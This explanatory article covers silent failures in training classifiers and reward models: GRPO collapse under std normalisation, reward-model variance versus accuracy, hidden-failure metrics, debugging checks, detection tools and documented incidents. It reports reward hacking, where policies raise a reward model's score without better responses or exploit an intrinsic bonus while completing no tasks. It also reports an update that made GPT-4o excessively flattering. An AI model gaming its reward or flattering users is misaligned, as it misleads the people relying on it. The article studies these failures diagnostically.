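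When every attempt in a group failed, all of them received the same task reward, so most of the differences in reward came from the bonus. Dividing these differences by their standard deviation increased them from about 0.1 to between 5 and 9. Making the bonus ten times smaller had no effect, because the division cancelled the reduction. Every ALFWorld run, with models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, collapsed if it kept the bonus throughout and used the ordinary division on all groups. The agents ended up predicting their observations perfectly while completing almost no tasks.

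Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation prevented the collapse. The 4-billion-parameter model then had a success rate of 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO without the bonus. With neither the bonus nor the division, the rate was 52.6%, so the bonus brought no measurable benefit. When Wang kept the division but replaced the bonus with random noise of the same variance, success fell to 23.4% but not to zero. This suggests that a total collapse also requires a signal that the policy can learn to exploit.

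These results come from a single-author preprint, and many of the settings had only one run. The bonus came from a fixed rule, not a learned reward model. The software also normalised up to 200 steps together, which allows normalised values of up to about 14. With a group of four responses, they cannot exceed 1.5, so a reward model with nearly tied scores might do less damage. Leaving out the division avoids the amplification, but low-variance prompts then contribute little again.

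Adam does not solve the problem either, because it does not change each prompt's share of the batch gradient. Razin and colleagues used Adam in their 2023 experiments, including those with exact gradients, and training on the affected inputs was still extremely slow.

### Why some reward errors help

High variance does not guarantee fast progress toward the best response. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved that a policy can stall around mediocre responses even when it trains on the true reward. If each response has its own logit, that logit changes at a rate of

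probability of the response × (its score − average score).

A mediocre response that is already common can therefore gain probability much faster than an excellent one that is rare.

For example, suppose the best response scores 1 and starts with a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one scores 0.8 and starts at 10%, and many rare, bad ones score −1. The average score is initially about −0.82, and the logit of the mediocre response grows about 90 times as fast as that of the best one. By the time the mediocre response reaches 99%, the best one has fallen to about 0.001%. The average score is now close to 0.8, so even the best response is only slightly better than average. At η = 1, the best response would take at least 200,000 more steps to become more likely than the mediocre one.

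If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, the policy doesn't get stuck producing it, and the probability of the best response passes 50% after about 500 steps. This benefit depends on the mediocre response being much more common than the best one at the start, and on the two having little in common. If they are similar, learning the mediocre response can also make the best one more likely.

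Shang and colleagues also identify errors that do little harm. A wrong score usually has no effect if the policy almost never gives that response, or if the score is below the policy's average, because the response then doesn't gain probability. By contrast, a bad response with a mediocre score can stall the policy even if the score is too low for that response to end up the most likely one.

They used these distinctions to build a "harm-aware" version of ranking accuracy. Ordinary accuracy counts an error whenever a rejected response scores at least as high as the preferred one. The new version does not count the error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average for that prompt. They tested it by training four language models of one to three billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward.

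Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 for every policy, and some of the correlations in the comparison were negative. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, predicted the gain much less well than accuracy on the policy's training prompts. The distinction between harmful and harmless errors therefore explains only a small part of what makes a reward model useful.

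The theory covers training on one prompt at a time, with exact gradients and a policy whose logits are linear in its weights. A second experiment provides some evidence that stalling also occurs in real language models. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once, giving half the reward for each one it followed. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one. In those cases, rewarding only responses that followed both could teach it both. In other cases the half rewards worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the initial probabilities are not enough to tell which reward is better.

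### High variance with the wrong scores

A reward model with high variance moves the policy quickly, but possibly in the wrong direction. In reward hacking, the policy raises the reward model's score without improving its responses, or while making them worse. Of the four public reward models that Razin and colleagues compared, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy they tested and the lowest score on the RewardBench benchmark, 65.4 compared with 90.9 for the best. Policies trained with RM-Gemma-2B made the largest gains in the reward model's own scores, but these gains did not translate into a higher true reward.

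The best balance between accuracy and variance depends on the length of training. In the Pythia experiment, training on the imperfect reward models produced faster gains at first, but the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall if training continued. The risk was greatest with reward models that were accurate on other models' responses but not on the policy's own. One example was the reward model trained on no pairs from the policy, which had the highest accuracy of the five trained models on other models' responses and the lowest on the policy's own.

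Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached the same true reward with less drift from the initial policy. Developers who can accept a slower run may therefore prefer a more accurate reward model, especially if they rely on the policy's existing behaviour.

Low variance in the reward model's scores does no harm in best-of-N sampling, which generates several responses and returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, because no gradient is computed from them. A model that scores two responses 0.501 and 0.500 selects the same one as a model that scores them 1 and 0.

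## Failures that the usual metrics hide, and how to detect them

A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still stall the policy trained on it, because ranking accuracy does not depend on how far apart the scores are. Other failures also go unnoticed because the code runs to the end, the loss falls to a plausible value, and the reported metric is about the same as for a model that had learned nothing.

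Developers can test a metric for this weakness by calculating it for a model that ignores its input. If 1% of examples are harmful, for instance, a model that labels every example harmless is 99% accurate. The table lists six common metrics that can look normal when training has failed.

| Metric | Failure it hides | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when one class is rare | The classifier gives every input the same output | Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate |
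| Mean loss | The classifier has learned only the class frequencies, or is badly wrong on a small group | Loss for each class or group, next to that of a constant predictor |
| Gradient norm of the whole network | Gradients vanish in the early layers | Gradient norm of each layer |
| Gradient norm after clipping | Gradients explode | Gradient norm before clipping |
| Best score of several seeds | Many of the runs fail | Scores of all runs, including failed ones |
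| Pairwise ranking accuracy | The policy's own responses get nearly equal scores | Reward variance among the policy's responses to one prompt |

The mean loss hides small groups because it weights them by their size. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 99.9% on most examples but only 1% on a group that makes up 0.5% of the data, its mean loss is 0.024. The whole-network gradient norm similarly hides layers with small gradients. If the last layer's norm is 1 and the first layer's is a millionth, the combined norm differs from 1 only in the thirteenth decimal place. If the norm is logged after clipping with a threshold of 1, norms of 1.5 and 50,000 both appear as 1.

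### Checks before the full run

The easiest check is the loss before the first update. A new head should assign roughly equal probability to each outcome, which gives a loss of about ln C for C classes, and ln 2 ≈ 0.693 for a yes/no classifier or a reward model. If the output bias is set to match a 1% class frequency, the expected loss is 0.056. HaloGuard's original random head would have started with a loss of about 1.7 on average, because the difference between its two logits had a standard deviation of about 3.8.

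An initial loss far above the expected value means that the untrained model is too confident, but this isn't always a fault. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, found that two widely used families of image classifiers start at two to six times ln C when set up for ten classes. A loss at the expected value doesn't show that the backbone works, because a head whose weights are all zero gives exactly ln 2 whatever the backbone computes.

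The next check is to turn off dropout and weight decay and train on a tiny batch, such as 16 harmful and 16 harmless examples, until the loss is close to zero. A network with millions of weights can memorise 32 examples, so a loss that stays well above zero points to a fault in the data, the gradient, the optimiser or the step size.

A network can lower its loss on a tiny batch even when its early layers aren't learning. Gwardys injected 17 kinds of bug into 103 models and tested whether the loss on one batch fell by at least 10% in 100 steps. The test detected 89% of the cases with a learning rate of zero, but it never detected a bug that cut off the gradient halfway through the network, because the later layers could lower the loss on their own. A stricter test that required the loss to reach almost zero might detect more bugs.

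### Checks during the run

Developers should log each layer's gradient norm before clipping and its relative update size, which is the norm of the change in the layer's weights divided by the norm of the weights. With Adam, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and weights of magnitude about 0.02, a typical relative update is at most about 0.0005 per step.

If a layer has a normal gradient but its weights do not change, the layer may be missing from the optimiser. This happens when a developer replaces the model's head after creating the optimiser, so the new head keeps its initial weights. BF16 rounding can also leave weights unchanged, so the developer should compare the stored weights before and after the step, not the update the optimiser computed. A tiny gradient with a normal update usually means that Adam has rescaled the gradient, and the layer may be following noise. The sizes of the gradient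 and the update do not show whether the layer is learning the right thing.

For ReLU networks, the share of inactive units shows how much of the network has stopped learning. The developer has to measure it on many varied inputs, because a healthy unit that responds to 1% of inputs would be inactive throughout a batch of 32 in 72% of cases, but almost never throughout 1,000 inputs. GELU units rarely have a slope of exactly zero, so the developer can instead count slopes below a small threshold. A low share of inactive units does not show that the active ones are useful.

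Measuring the spread of outputs across inputs immediately reveals a classifier that gives every input the same output. In networks with batch normalisation, this measurement can mislead at the start of training. In Gwardys's tests, an untrained MobileNetV3's logits differed between images by about 10⁻¹⁰ in evaluation mode but by 0.04 in training mode. A wide spread shows only that the output depends on the input in some way.

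### Checks after the run

To measure recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, the developer chooses the threshold that flags, say, 1% of harmless held-out examples and measures what fraction of harmful ones it also flags. Scores unrelated to harm would flag about 1% of the harmful examples.

The result is reliable only with enough examples of both classes. With 1,000 harmless examples, a single example determines the threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate. If the classifier catches 40 of 50 harmful examples, the true recall could plausibly be between 67% and 89%. High recall can also leave operators with many false alarms. If 1% of real prompts are harmful and a classifier has 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, only about 45% of the prompts it flags are harmful. And if harmful test prompts contain the same telltale keywords as the training data, a classifier that depends on those keywords can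 still have high recall.

Running a training setup with several seeds shows how often it works. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (*AUTOTRAINER*, 2021) trained a 34-layer ReLU network on handwritten digits 100 times with the same script. In 80 runs, a large share of the units died and the average training accuracy was 11%, close to guessing. The other 20 runs averaged 85%. Repeated runs do not reveal a fault they all share, such as a misleading feature in the training data.

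A constant predictor needs no training and gives the score that any useful model has to beat. For data with 10% harmful examples, the best constant prediction has a loss of 0.325. For a reward model, a simple rule such as "prefer the longer response" is usually harder to beat than random guessing.

Another comparison is to shuffle the training labels across examples and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of checkpoint and threshold. For a reward model, this means choosing the preferred response in each pair at random. The model can then learn only the class frequencies, so its results on held-out examples with their true labels should match those of the constant predictor. If the model trained on the real labels does no better than the one trained on shuffled labels, it has learned nothing that generalises.

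If a model trained on shuffled labels scores above chance on held-out data, that points to a problem in the evaluation. For example, choosing the best of 20 runs on a test set of 200 pairs gives a ranking accuracy of about 57% by luck. The data has to be held out because a large network can memorise shuffled labels and reach a low training loss.

### Illustration: a harm classifier that never flags anything

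In this invented example, a team adds a one-logit head to a pretrained decoder, which reads text from left to right, and trains it on prompts of which 2% are harmful. Validation accuracy is 98.0%, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.098.

The classifier has the same accuracy and loss as the best constant predictor. The team then runs it on 1,000 different prompts, and the logit is −3.89 every time. This corresponds to a probability of 2%, so the classifier has learned only how common harmful prompts are.

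The gradients for individual prompts cancel when the team averages them over a large batch. The averaged gradient is close to zero in every layer, which looks like a vanishing gradient, but the gradient for one harmful prompt has a normal size, even in the early layers.

Next, the team trains on 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts. The loss does not fall below 0.69, which rules out the shortage of harmful examples as the cause. The head receives identical hidden states for all prompts, and the first-layer states at the same position are also identical. If training had damaged only the top layers, the first-layer states would still differ.

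The model can't fit the tiny batch because its head reads the hidden state of the first token. The team had copied this from code written for BERT, where the first token can attend to the whole text. In a decoder, it can attend only to itself, and here it is the same start marker in every prompt, so the head always gets the same input. The model fits the tiny batch when the head reads the last token instead. The team still has to measure recall and test harmless prompts that contain violent words.

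### Illustration: a reward model that stalls its policy

In this second invented example, a reward model ranks 80% of held-out pairs correctly. A team uses it to train a policy with GRPO, but after 500 updates the average score has barely changed.

The team samples 16 responses to each of several hundred prompts. For about 70% of the prompts, all 16 responses have the same score, so these prompts give GRPO no learning signal. The responses differ in wording and length, which makes exact ties unlikely. Every score is between 36 and 44 and is a multiple of 0.25.

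This pattern points to rounding, since BF16 numbers between 32 and 64 are 0.25 apart. The scores had settled around 40 under the Bradley–Terry loss, and the software that runs the reward model computes its head in BF16. When the team computes the head in 32-bit precision, the ties disappear and the standard deviation of the scores for responses to one prompt is 0.02. The ranking test missed the problem because the two responses in each pair came from different language models, and their scores typically differed by about 3 points.

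The recovered differences could still be noise, which GRPO would amplify. The team therefore asks annotators to compare 400 pairs of the policy's own responses. If the reward model agrees with the annotators about half the time, more precise arithmetic will not help. The margin of error is about 5 points, so 60% agreement would show that rounding had removed a real signal. Adding pairs of the policy's own responses to the training data may also help, because it raised reward variance in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

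### Automatic detection

Three recent tools automate parts of this procedure. AUTOTRAINER monitors a run for five problems: vanishing gradients, exploding gradients, dying ReLUs, oscillating loss and slow convergence. It reports vanishing gradients only when the gradient norm falls steeply from the last layer to the early ones, the norm in the early layers is very small, and accuracy is low. When it finds a problem, it restarts training with a standard remedy, such as a different activation function.

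*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes TrainCheck, which infers rules from training programs known to work. One rule is that an optimiser step must change the weights. TrainCheck then tests each step of a new run against these rules.

The torchtest2 library runs 18 checks on a single batch before training starts, including whether every weight receives a gradient and whether the output for one example depends on the others in the batch. TheDeepChecker, an earlier tool from Ben Braiek and Khomh, runs checks before training, does a test on one batch and monitors the training run.

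| Tool | Test material | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOTRAINER | 316 problems in 262 models | all | none on 233 normal models |
| TrainCheck | 20 real silent errors | 18 | rate below 2% with five or six reference programs |
| torchtest2 | 2,561 injected bugs in 191 models that were new to the tool | 78% | failure reported for 6% of unmodified models, some of them correctly |

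These results are not comparable, because the tools were tested on different faults. AUTOTRAINER's perfect score comes from its developers, who ran the faulty training scripts repeatedly until the problems appeared. *An automated monitoring and repairing system for DNN training* reports another perfect score for a later version, on 701 models and eight problems. Gwardys's monitor, which looks for similar symptoms, caught only 48% of the injected bugs and raised an alarm on 13% of the unmodified models. It used Gwardys's own thresholds, so AUTOTRAINER itself might have done better.

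AUTOTRAINER's rules for gradients and dying ReLUs apply only when accuracy is low, which is a more serious limitation for safety classifiers. The rules would never flag a constant classifier with 99% accuracy. Developers would need to replace accuracy in these rules with a measure such as recall at a fixed false-alarm rate.

TrainCheck found all 18 errors within one training step of their first effect. Detectors that monitored loss, accuracy and gradient norm caught only two of the 20, both in runs where the model had stopped learning entirely. This is good evidence that the usual training curves miss programming errors. However, TrainCheck compares short fingerprints of the weights instead of their values, so it can detect that a layer has not changed, but not that the layer's gradient is a million times too small.

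False alarms also depend on the reference programs. In one case, Jiang and colleagues used rules from a single program, and 48 of the 100 violations that TrainCheck reported were irrelevant. They could dismiss these quickly because many concerned details specific to that program.

Torchtest2 caught 78% of the bugs, while trying to fit a single batch caught only 22% of them. The 78% is more informative than a result on familiar models, because Gwardys chose the 191 models and froze the software before running the test. Of the 14 unmodified models that failed a check with at least one seed, eight had the property the tool reported, five were false alarms and one failed because of the test set-up. Three of the eight ignored the mask that marks which tokens are padding. In an earlier test, the tool found a bug in a published image classifier that made its predictions depend on the other images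 in the batch. A similar bug in a safety classifier could make the verdict on one user's prompt depend on another user's prompt.

The tool does not flag vanishing gradients, even when their size differs 1,000-fold between the first and last layers. It also covers only a minority of real silent bugs. Gwardys classed nine of 28 reproduced cases from a programmers' forum as silent bugs, and judged that the tool could detect three of those nine and three of TrainCheck's 18 published errors. Most of the other silent bugs were in the code around the model, such as the data pipeline, the training loop or the software framework. None of these tools tests whether a classifier has learned to recognise harm or only keywords.

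Two new datasets may allow fairer comparisons. *Deep4ge* (2026) provides 14,227 training runs in seven fault categories, with measurements from every pass through the data. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026) introduces DynFault, which contains 5,542 runs made by injecting faults into 38 real programs. The loss exceeded a million in only 4.4% of the runs with any recorded data, so an alarm for an exploding loss would miss most of the faults. Both datasets cover ordinary neural networks, not fine-tuned language models.

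### Good results from fragile training

A training run can end with a good model even though a small disturbance would have ruined it. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used three reinforcement-learning algorithms to teach a simulated robot to run, then briefly raised the learning rate partway through training, when all three were performing about equally well. Training with PPO collapsed and never recovered, while training with SAC and TD3 continued normally.

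This supports the limited claim that similar performance can go with very different stability. The paper also argues that language models can become more fragile as they improve, but bases this largely on other developers' reports of loss spikes in models such as GPT-3 and PaLM. Its experiments did not include classifiers or reward models.

The paper also combines several measurements, including how well the gradients of different mini-batches agree, into one summary of the state of training. In runs that collapsed, this summary drifted out of its normal range beforehand. The analysis was retrospective, so it does not show that the summary could predict a collapse during training. The analysis also adds little to the dispute over whether the gradient norm gives a useful warning of loss spikes.

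Developers can run a small version of this test by saving a checkpoint, briefly doubling the learning rate and seeing whether the loss returns to its previous course. A run that recovers from this disturbance may still fail to recover from others.

### Masked gradients

An uninformative gradient can also make a finished classifier look more robust than it is. Many robustness tests search for small input changes that alter the classifier's decision, using the gradient of its output with respect to its input rather than its weights. If that gradient is close to zero or mostly random, the search may miss these changes. Saturation can cause this, and so can a processing step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on this effect. Passing a gradient-based test is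 therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the developers also show that the gradient is informative or confirm the result with tests that do not use it.

### Documented incidents

In 2022, a bug in the training of BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion parameters, went unnoticed for 10 days while loss and accuracy looked normal. For layers with copies on several GPUs, the software clipped the gradient on only the first GPU, so the copies slowly drifted apart. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, where merging the copies after 4,000 steps raised the test loss by 4.7%. They also mention BloombergGPT, whose loss stopped falling for seven days before its developers noticed.

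Hardware can cause similar problems. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes GPUs that make calculation errors without reporting them, often because of ageing. Some pass general stress tests and fail only on particular training data. ByteDance dealt with 40 such incidents using a tool that replays the original training workload.

All of these incidents happened while companies or research groups were training language models. The evidence on safety classifiers and reward models comes mainly from research and development, including HaloGuard's first training phase, in which the classifier labeled responses based on their prompts.

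A related failure reached users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and withdrew it within days. OpenAI said that its offline tests had looked good and that a new reward signal based on users' ratings had weakened its main reward signal. The fault lay in the combination of rewards, and OpenAI's account does not suggest that gradients had vanished or stalled.

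The risk that vanishing or stalled gradients have silently damaged a deployed safety classifier or reward model is inferred from research settings. Public records are a poor guide to how often this happens. Of the 88 silent training errors that Jiang and colleagues studied, 86 came from public code repositories and forums and only two from industrial reports. Such a collection would miss failures that companies find and fix privately.
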